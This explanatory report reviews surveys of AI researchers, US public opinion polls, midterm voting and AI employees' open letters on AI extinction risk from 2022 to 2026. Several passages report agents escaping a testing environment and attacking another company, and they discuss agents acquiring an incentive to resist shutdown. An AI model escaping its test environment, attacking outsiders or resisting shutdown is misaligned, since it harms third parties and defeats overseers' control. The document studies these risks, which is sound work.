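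Others objected to the project's funding, some of which came from organisations linked to effective altruism. This movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the movement's campaigns, said some people in AI felt the movement drew attention away from other issues.

Grace replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers take existential risk seriously, even if that is not the only thing worth knowing. She conceded that the complaint about funding was "probably hard to head off", but said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the complaint about framing with more data. The project had asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four different wordings, and the median was 5% for three and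 10% for the other.

This shows that the figure does not depend on a single awkward phrase. But all four wordings mentioned an outcome like extinction, so they cannot show what researchers would say if nobody had raised it. UCL's open question does show that. Dietterich also claims that almost any result could have supported alarming conclusions. This goes too far, because respondents were free to answer zero, and a median of zero would have been very reassuring. His strongest point is that most people who answer such questions are not doing a careful risk analysis. Somebody who answers "5" may never have thought about the matter before and might answer "1" or "10" next week. The average of many such guesses shows that researchers don't dismiss the possibility, but it does not measure the danger.

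AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at five leading conferences or in one journal in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median probability respondents gave to extinction or similar disempowerment had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The fullest journalistic account is in Hungarian, in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

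Perhaps worried researchers were simply more willing to reply. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worked through this possibility for the 2023 results in an online discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If a share *r* of respondents are worried, and worried people are *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share of worried people is

*r* / (*r* + *k*(1 − *r*)).

In 2023 about 40% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% to an existential catastrophe. If worried researchers were three times as likely as others to reply, the true share would be 18%, which Christiano rounds to 20%. Even with quite a strong bias like this, the 51% of respondents in 2024 would correspond to about 26% of the field.

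Nobody knows what *k* is. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, but that does not show whether worried and unworried researchers did. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and told Scientific American that such surveys may attract junior people with less e-mail to answer. She also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out conferences on AI ethics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Such people might expect both larger benefits and larger dangers.

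### Why 3% and 51% are compatible

The UCL team and AI Impacts surveyed researchers within six months of each other, so a change of opinion probably doesn't explain most of the difference between their results. The surveys differed in their participants, but much more in their questions.

Priya, a hypothetical researcher, builds AI systems that read medical scans. When a surveyor asks her how likely AI is to ever cause human extinction or something comparable, she says 10%. When another surveyor asks what worries her most, she says misinformation, because she saw a faked video of a politician that morning and expects many more. AI Impacts would count her among the 51% and UCL among the 97%. Her answers are consistent because the first is about how likely an event is and the second is about which problem matters most to her.

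Answers to another part of the 2024 survey suggest that many respondents think as Priya does. AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83% chose substantial or extreme concern for the spread of false information, 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Many of that 46% would probably have chosen something else if they could name only one worry, which may explain why very few named misaligned AI first.

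It is harder to tell whether Priya's 10% estimate influences anything she does. If she believed in a one-in-ten chance of human extinction the way she believes her brakes might fail, it would seem far worse to her than misinformation. She may have good reasons to put it second, such as thinking it is decades away or that her work on medical scans has no bearing on it. Or she may have made up the number to answer the question and then forgotten it. The surveys don't show which is true because they record researchers' opinions, not what they have done.

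In 2024, 72% of respondents wanted more work on AI safety, but respondents disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When AI Impacts asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

### Newer evidence

The 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. The survey probably underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it sampled. Several smaller studies are more recent.

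*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The fear is that AI systems could improve their successors faster than people could follow. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that progress would become explosive. The interviewees were chosen for their prominence, so they do not represent the field, but the difference suggests that a sample with too few company researchers could understate concern about this risk.

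*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts in a late-2025 Delphi study, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds. The experts considered 24 risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. The threshold for a catastrophe was much lower than in the AI Impacts surveys, because it included financial losses above $100 billion. A cyberattack causing losses that large would count, so this result doesn't show that experts expect human extinction within five years.

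By the autumn of 2026, warnings were also coming from inside AI companies. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that prominent AI scientists backed an Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2024, only 34% had preferred a slower pace. Opinion may have shifted, but the questions differed, and offering the option to stop may attract people who would not have chosen "slower" from a list of speeds.

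Researchers still disagree about the size of the risk. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Sweden put the probability at 60–80%, others thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and others said that nobody knew enough to give a number.

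### Researchers' own reasons for low concern

In early 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Gates interviewed 97 researchers, 92 of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. Some explained in their own words why they were unworried, which survey percentages do not show. Gates put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. The second, a version of instrumental convergence, was that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Interviewees were split on both.

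Some of those who rejected the first argument expected researchers to solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI. This is plausible for ordinary failures, because customers will not pay for an assistant that ignores them. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to make their systems follow instructions, and by 2026 chatbots did this far better than in 2022. But customers can complain only about failures they see. The argument Gates presented concerns a system capable enough to hide a failure, or to do irreversible harm the first time it fails, and commercial feedback would help little with either. It is also unclear whose work counts as "normal development". The 72% who wanted more safety research in 2024 presumably thought the existing effort was not enough.

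Others said that developers would test their systems and add safeguards before releasing them. Developers do test them, but the objection assumes that they can run a test safely and that its results will hold outside the laboratory. The first assumption has been weaker since 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of their testing environment and attacked another AI company, as NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* recounts. The incident exposed a dangerous behaviour while the damage was still limited, so developers could correct it. But the test harmed an outsider, whereas Gates's interviewees were counting on tests to find the danger before it reached anyone, and with a more capable system the damage might not be limited.

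The most common objection to the second argument was that nobody would design an AI's objective in a way that made it resist shutdown. This mostly fails to answer instrumental convergence, because the incentive to resist shutdown can arise without anyone designing it. The company with the 10,000 invoices gave its agent no objective about shutdown. The agent had the incentive because it could not finish the invoices if it was off, and a designer would have to do something specific to remove that incentive. The objection is stronger if it means that AI systems will not pursue any single objective so relentlessly. One of Field's respondents argued that language models are not agents and have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". That was a fair description of a chatbot that answers one question and stops, but it fits current products less well because companies have since turned the same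 models into agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The OpenAI incident shows that such agents can do things their developers did not want, but it is not direct evidence that they want to survive.

Many interviewees thought advanced AI was far off, and events have weakened this reason more than any other. Three-quarters thought people would build it eventually. Of those, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, with some giving more than one answer. 22% of all interviewees said it would never happen, most often because they could not see how current methods would lead to it. The AI Impacts surveys show how quickly such expectations changed. In each round, researchers estimated the year by which there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

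| Survey year | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The forecast date for human-level AI hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 17 years earlier over the next two. A researcher who was 35 in 2022 and expected it in 2059 could leave the problem to her successors, but if she now expects it in 2042, she would still be working when it arrived.

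These dates depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than for tasks, though the two questions sound nearly the same. The respondents evidently had no settled picture of the future. Some experts also doubt that present methods will suffice. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

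Expectations about the next few years have nonetheless become much more concrete. In a spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert saw a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, suggests why scientists were slow to make such predictions. AI had gone through "winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much, so academics learned to stress rigorous results and avoid predictions. The paper adds that it has become very hard to find a concrete task that researchers would confidently say AI won't be able to do for a long time.

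Believing that AGI will come seems to make people more likely to worry about it. In the UCL survey, about 5% of researchers who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Gates similarly found that interviewees who accepted either argument for risk were quite likely to expect AGI at some point. But many who expected AGI still rejected the arguments, so expecting it sooner would remove only one of the reasons for low concern.

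Seventeen of Gates's interviewees were more concerned about people misusing AI than about AI escaping control, and eleven thought humanity faced greater dangers from other sources. Both views are about priorities, so a researcher can hold either and still accept that the risk is real. The UCL results suggest that concern about misuse was still common two years later.

### From concern to work

Accepting the argument did not usually lead a researcher to work on the problem. Of the 55 people whose answers Gates recorded, 13 were potentially interested in alignment research. This probably overstates interest across the whole group, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. Those who declined often said that it was not their problem because they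 had other skills and priorities, or that they were not at the forefront of the relevant research. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems first.

A specialist in medical imaging may be right that she could contribute little. The demand for examples was also reasonable in 2022, when researchers mostly had to argue about hypothetical machines, but incidents such as the one at OpenAI have since partly met it. Other interviewees assumed that companies, governments or society would keep the technology under control. They could be right only if enough other people were doing that work.

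By late 2026, researchers who were convinced that powerful AI was close did not always act on that belief either. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes researchers who say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, "but otherwise seem to live their lives as before". Gates's follow-up comes closest to measuring engagement. In it, 51% of the interviewees reported a lasting change in their beliefs, while 15% said they had done something new at work because of the interview.

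## Public opinion on AI risk, 2022 to 2026

AI researchers encounter arguments about catastrophe in their work, while most other people rely on the news to learn of them. The public nonetheless became much more aware of the risk between 2022 and 2026. By autumn 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI worried them, though far fewer treated it as a main reason to choose a candidate. The Hart polls never found a majority worried about nanotechnology.

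### Naming AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans five times, in an open question, to name three possible causes of human extinction. It recruits its 300 volunteers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk) gives the share who named AI each time. The other columns show how far chance could have moved each result if the volunteers had been a random sample.

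| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error | Change since previous survey | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 | +5 | 0 to 10 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 | +3 | −2 to 8 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 | +9 | 3 to 15 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | ±5 | +10 | 3 to 17 |

A change between two surveys is less certain than either result, because both contain chance errors. For the latest rise, the margin is

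1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300) ≈ 0.072,

or about 7 points either way. The true rise could therefore have been as small as 3 points or as large as 17. The rise between 2023 and 2024 could easily be chance. Over the whole period the share rose by 27 points, with a margin of about 6, so the long upward trend is much more secure than any single step in it.

The Observatory also thinks the share is growing faster than before, though it calls this more speculative. The share grew by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by about 1.25 points a month after that if the latest survey took place in August. But the difference between the rates, 0.8 points a month, has a margin of error of about 1.1, so steady growth would fit the data too. Both rates depend on the December 2025 result, so if it was a few points too low by chance, the earlier rise would look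 too slow and the later one too fast.

These margins do not account for changes in who volunteers. The Observatory also warns that some participants do not take every question seriously and that some answers contradict each other. Its figures may be too high for the country as a whole. A few months after the Observatory estimated 15% for the United States, Rethink Priorities estimated only 9% for British adults. The two countries may differ, but people who earn money by answering questions online may also think of AI more readily than most.

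When the figure was 24%, Otto, who reported it for the Observatory, concluded that "an appreciable minority" was concerned. He thought majority support was still unlikely for regulation aimed specifically at extinction rather than job losses. He expected support to extend beyond those who named AI, because the Observatory's earlier studies had found that even some people it counted as unaware supported a government-mandated pause.

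### What people answer when a pollster names the danger

Many more people express concern when the question mentions it. In late September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico, and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results. The table compares these polls with the September CBS News poll and two from October. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran one of the October polls, covered by the Los Angeles Times. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos ran the other, covered by The Pulse of NH.

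| Poll | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | How concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Politico, September | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News, September | Whether they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people | Most did |
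| AP-NORC, October | How important it was for the government to keep AI under human control | About 8 in 10 extremely or very |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |

The headline figures range from 73% to 33% partly because they include answers of different strength. Someone who sees a 2% chance of extinction can sensibly say she is "somewhat concerned", but she would probably not call the risk high. The shares giving stronger answers are much closer together, at about a third of Americans under each of the three wordings. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned. In the Politico poll, 37% considered the destruction of humanity a significant risk or almost certain, and in the October poll, 33% saw a high risk.

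This third may not be the same people as the 34% who named AI in the Observatory's survey. Someone could name AI third, after nuclear war and climate change, and still think it very unlikely to end humanity, while people who never think of AI until a pollster brings it up might call the risk high.

The 17% who chose "almost certain" are hard to interpret. The question was whether AI would *eventually* destroy humanity, and a person can believe that about the distant future and still save for retirement. Many of these respondents would presumably live differently if they expected it within their lifetime. Some may also have chosen the most extreme answer to show how much they dislike AI.

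Most of these questions do not distinguish an AI that escapes control from one that a criminal or a government uses as a weapon. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between the two, and 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents. 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen. Like the AI researchers' answers about their main worry, these answers show only which danger people put first.

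Extinction ranked last among the AI risks in the October poll. Respondents were much more likely to see a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73%), eliminate many jobs (65%), leave people unable to make decisions without it (62%) or increase economic inequality (54%). This order is reasonable if respondents were judging likelihood, since AI agents had already hacked a company, while human extinction has no precedent. A person who multiplied likelihood by severity might well put extinction first.

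#### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Wording also affects how many people seem to want to halt AI development. When Politico offered two positions, 48% chose the one saying that AI is "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% chose the one saying that they should continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Evidently, many people who would choose a pause over continuing prefer to slow down when that is an option. CBS News likewise concluded that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

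Asked about the current pace of AI development, 64% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll said it was too fast, 27% said it was about right and 8% said it was too slow. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

That is a far larger majority than Otto thought likely ten months earlier, but the proposal was also broader than the one he had in mind, so people who worried only about jobs or chatbots could support it too. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect the workforce as to want it to keep AI under human control. It also takes far less time to support a rule in an interview than to campaign for one on evenings and weekends.

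### The break-ins and warnings of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The news was unusual because it showed AI systems causing real damage that their developer had not intended. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of the most advanced systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, joined the call. Some industry leaders had also warned that AI could kill everyone.

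Such warnings might persuade people because a slowdown would seem to hurt the companies that asked for it. Anadolu Agency reports that about half of Americans in the Politico poll thought the AI leaders who gave these warnings were sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make the products seem more powerful. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The two results are compatible, because a person can believe that an executive fears his own product and still not trust him to manage it.

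The Observatory guesses that awareness rose in 2026 because AI became more capable and because of the "rogue AI summer" and the media attention it received. The break-in is a plausible cause because it gave people a concrete example of something they previously had to imagine a future machine doing. There was never such an example for nanotechnology. The executives' September appeals cannot explain the 34% figure, because the Observatory had published it by the end of August.

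The evidence that the break-in raised awareness also has gaps. The Observatory took no reading between December 2025 and the summer, so the whole rise could have happened by June. Awareness had also risen by 9 points in the 20 months before December 2025, when no such incident had occurred. Other fears about AI were growing too. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the share of American workers who worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose by 7 points in a year, to 27%. A break-in at an AI company is unlikely to have caused that increase. More capable products and more news about AI could have caused both.

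Quinnipiac polled Americans before and after the summer. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. The incidents and warnings therefore did not turn people against AI in every respect. This is only weak evidence that they did not affect fear of extinction, since someone can be alarmed by rogue agents and still expect their own use of chatbots to go on as before.

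To establish the cause, a pollster would have needed to ask the Observatory's question every week or two from the spring onwards. A jump within days of the news, after months of slow growth, would point strongly to the break-in. Interviewing the same people twice would be better. Suppose that in June 24% of a panel named AI, both among those who later heard about the break-in and among those who did not. By August the share had risen to 40% in the first group and 28% in the second, so the first group's rise was 12 points larger. That difference could overstate the effect of the break-in, because people who heard about it probably also saw more of the other news about AI. The pollster could reduce this problem by comparing people who had followed AI news equally closely before July.

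An experimenter could remove it by randomly choosing who reads about the break-in, as in tests of safety messages. But by August many people in the comparison group would already have heard the story. Researchers could easily and cheaply ask people why they named AI, though people may not know what changed their minds.

### Risk to society and risk to oneself

People generally consider AI more dangerous to society than to themselves. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 American adults online for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025 (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They asked how risky and how beneficial AI would be for society, for the average American and for the respondent. The table shows the share who chose one of the top two answers on a five-point scale.

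| AI will be … | Very or extremely risky | Very or extremely beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| for society | 48.6% | 25.5% |
| for the average American | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| for me personally | 24.1% | 25.3% |

These labels come from the survey's summary. The detailed results call the same two answers "mostly" and "very" risky, so respondents may have chosen something milder than "extremely". This affects how alarmed they appear, but not the gap, because all three questions used the same scale.

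Twice as many people saw a serious risk to society as saw one to themselves. But respondents rated benefits about the same for society and for themselves, so they were not just choosing more moderate answers whenever a question was about them.

Part of the gap makes sense. If AI takes a third of all jobs, that is a disaster for society, but two-thirds of workers will keep theirs and may have good reasons to expect to. False news could damage elections without doing much harm to any one voter. This explains why people might rate the risk to society 14 points above the risk to the average American, but not why they rate the risk to themselves a further 11 points lower. In a representative sample, people's own risks should roughly average out to the average person's risk, so the lower ratings for themselves suggest that some were too optimistic. Comparing percentages above a cut-off is only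 a rough test, because a few people at very high risk could raise the average.

Human extinction would kill the respondent too, so someone who expected AI to cause it within twenty years could not consistently call AI very risky for society but harmless to herself. The 24-point gap therefore suggests that many people had other harms in mind, or expected the catastrophe to come after their own deaths. The survey's introduction probably encouraged people to think of other harms, because its description of AI mentioned self-driving cars, photo applications that recognise faces and music recommendations, along with medical, military and police uses. If people were thinking of a remote catastrophe, the gap should be widest among the oldest respondents. Eom and colleagues do not report the gap by age, but 57% of people aged 18 to 25 saw a serious risk to society, compared with 44% of those aged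 65 and over.

Other polls, using different questions, have also found that people rate AI as worse for society than for themselves. In Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* (November 2025), half of registered voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life, but only 37% called it good for society. While 58% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created within five years, 51% of employed voters considered it good for their current job. In the ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of October 2026, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them.

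This may be partly because people learn about the two kinds of risk in different ways. A teacher knows from experience that a chatbot helps her plan lessons, but she learns about AI's effects on society mostly from the news, which reports break-ins and not routine uses like lesson planning. Both of her answers could be fair summaries of what she has seen.

#### A growing difference between the parties

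Eom and colleagues found almost no difference between the parties in October 2025, when 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. A year later, every comparable poll showed a gap. In the October 2026 polls, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, and about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The Politico poll found a smaller gap, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk to humanity.

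These pollsters asked different questions, so their results cannot prove that the parties moved apart. President Trump's description of warnings about AI as a "hoax" would help explain such a change, because it gave his supporters a reason to doubt the warnings that was unrelated to the technology. Kahan's team had expected a similar division over nanotechnology, but too few people ever heard enough about it. The disagreement over AI is still one of degree, since most Trump voters also saw a risk to humanity.

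### AI as a reason to vote

Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked adults in 107 countries an open question about their country's most important problem. An average of 23% named the economy, according to Newsbomb's *Gallup* (2026), more than twice the share for any of the next most common answers, which were work, politics and security. In the United States, about a third named politics and government, which AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) describes as among the highest shares in the world. AI was not one of the leading answers.

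In this survey, whether people named the economy had little to do with their country's growth rate but a great deal to do with how they felt about their household income. If, as this suggests, people judge national problems largely by their own lives, a risk that only 24% consider serious for themselves will rarely come first. The survey was not about AI and ended before the events of 2026, so it cannot show how worried people in other countries were about AI.

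Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports how many registered voters in the United States, in the autumn of 2026, called each of 16 issues very important to their vote in the congressional elections. The economy came first with 84%. AI came eleventh with 44%, just behind abortion and gun policy and just ahead of the size of the federal government. AI was very important to 54% of those who supported Democratic candidates and 34% of those who supported Republicans. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, puts the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran at the top of voters' priorities.

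The 44% who called AI very important is still a much larger share than the 1% of Americans who named it as the country's top problem in Gallup's open question. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because this question named AI and let respondents call any number of issues very important.

Nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac that they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails for AI, as reported in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). The question mentioned no other policies, but real candidates differed on dozens of issues, so a voter could say yes and still vote based on health insurance. Voters might also have been unable to tell which candidate would do more about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on the subject, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both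 equally.

#### The exit polls

On election day, 3 November 2026, the polling firm SSRS asked voters how important several issues had been to the vote they had cast, so the question no longer involved a hypothetical candidate. SSRS conducted the interviews for a group of news organisations that included the major television networks and the Associated Press, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* (2026). Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) reproduces five of the results from a sample of 79,668, as a journalist posted them that night.

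| Issue | Crucial or major factor | Minor factor or none |
|---|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% | 10% |
| Cost of living | 89% | 11% |
| Iran war | 74% | 26% |
| Immigration enforcement | 73% | 27% |
| AI and data centres | 56% | 44% |

AI and data centres came last of the five issues, 33 points behind the cost of living. The 56% overstates how many votes the subject decided, because it combines "crucial" and "major" factor responses, and voters could give these for every issue. For example, 74% called the Iran war a crucial or major factor, but only about a third of voters called it crucial (Sen, 2026, *US midterm elections*). Sen reports that the top issues overall were the economy and the state of democracy.

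A more serious problem is that the item combined AI with data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and water, and by 2026 many Americans lived near one or feared they soon would. One voter might live next to a planned data centre and worry about his well and his electricity bill, but think that talk of extinction is nonsense. Another might live a hundred miles from the nearest one and fear that AI will escape human control. Both would call "AI and data centres" a major factor, and the poll would count them as the same.

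Even the wording of the question is uncertain. The post that Townhall reproduces uses the phrase "AI & data centers", while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. If the interviewers used the second phrase, the question was only about data centers, not AI in general.

Surveys that asked about data centres separately suggest that local and financial concerns were common. In June, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 77% of Americans worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares in both parties (Reuters, 2026). *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) describes an August survey in which researchers asked 1,000 adults whether they would oppose a data centre in their community, and why. Of those surveyed, 65% were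 opposed. In their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry, and the respondent quoted as an example wanted better regulation and proof of safety but did not mention extinction.

Opinions about AI and data centres are connected, however. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to them. Some people may oppose data centres because they fear AI. Others may think worse of AI because they dislike data centres, or may have taken both views from their party. A pollster could learn more by asking a random half of voters about "AI" and the other half about "data centres". To measure concern about catastrophe, though, the pollster would have to ask specifically about loss of control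 or extinction.

#### Votes on data centres

American voters approved 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that limited data centres, including an outright ban on building them in Ohio. Several candidates made the issue central to their campaigns, including Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Ohio with the support of voters who opposed data centres in their communities, as CBS News (2026) reported on election night. The August survey found that opponents of data centres nationwide were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. This does not establish that data centres changed anyone's vote, since people who already disliked Trump's government may also have disliked its building programme.

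A vote for a ban counts as engagement. The risk was mostly local, to water, quiet and household budgets. It was also unusually easy to act on, because voters only had to mark a box and could read in the measure exactly what would happen if it passed. A ban in one state may slow AI development a little, but companies can build elsewhere. Voters who mainly feared an AI beyond human control could support the ban, but it would not require anyone to test a system for safety before releasing it.

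## Employees of AI companies

Employees of AI companies work with systems that voters only read about, and some of them decide how their company trains and tests those systems. At first, very few spoke publicly about catastrophic risk. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees signed an open letter about the dangers of AI. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed another, but their requests were much less awkward for their employers.

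### The "Right to Warn" letter

Eleven of the 13 signatories in 2024 came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Six signatories withheld their names, The Hill reported. The group warned that AI could worsen inequality, spread misinformation and, if systems became autonomous, cause significant loss of life. They also accused companies of having "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, according to Stars and Stripes (2024).

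TechRepublic lists their four demands, none of which would have required a company to slow down. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, and to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company, regulators or independent organisations. They also wanted companies to accept open criticism that revealed no trade secrets, and to stop retaliating against whistleblowers.

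The signatories reasoned that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal conduct, but in 2024 few laws addressed the risks that worried the signatories. An engineer who thought her company was testing a dangerous model carelessly might have had nothing illegal to report.

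A dispute over OpenAI's exit terms had begun about two weeks earlier. Departing employees could allegedly lose their vested equity if they broke a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. This equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned, could be worth far more than their salaries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 18 May that the provision "embarrassed" him and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

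The threat of losing vested equity can deter former employees from criticising a company even if the company never carries it out. Lena, a hypothetical engineer, leaves with vested equity worth $2 million. She thinks there is a 5% chance of losing it if she criticises the company in public, so speaking up has an expected cost of $100,000. If she says nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether she has no complaints or is protecting her money.

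Platformer complained that the signatories gave few details of what had gone wrong. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from a Northwestern University centre, called it disappointing that they focused on contracts instead of the dangers of AI. The letter did contain little about how OpenAI handled any particular risk, but the signatories' main complaint was that their contracts prevented them from giving such details. Readers therefore cannot tell from the lack of detail whether there were serious failures.

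### From scattered departures to a mass statement

Over the next two years, insiders who spoke publicly were often leaving their companies. In June 2025, the news site Axios counted at least ten people, including senior managers, who had left leading AI companies over serious concerns about the technology, according to Holod's *СМИ* (2025), a Russian news report. A month earlier, CNBC had interviewed more than a dozen AI professionals, who described tighter deadlines and shortcuts in safety testing. Some withheld their names because they were not authorised to speak, according to NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, which carried the story.

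In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned, warning in a letter that "the world is in peril". He did not say exactly why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described several others who quit in protest or made their concerns public around the same time.

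Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees also signed a letter that year urging limits on military uses of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their claim that the government was trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They were describing a danger of pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each believes that few others do. A long list of signatures can correct that mistake about military uses of AI or about extinction risk.

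The statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They wanted the ability to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

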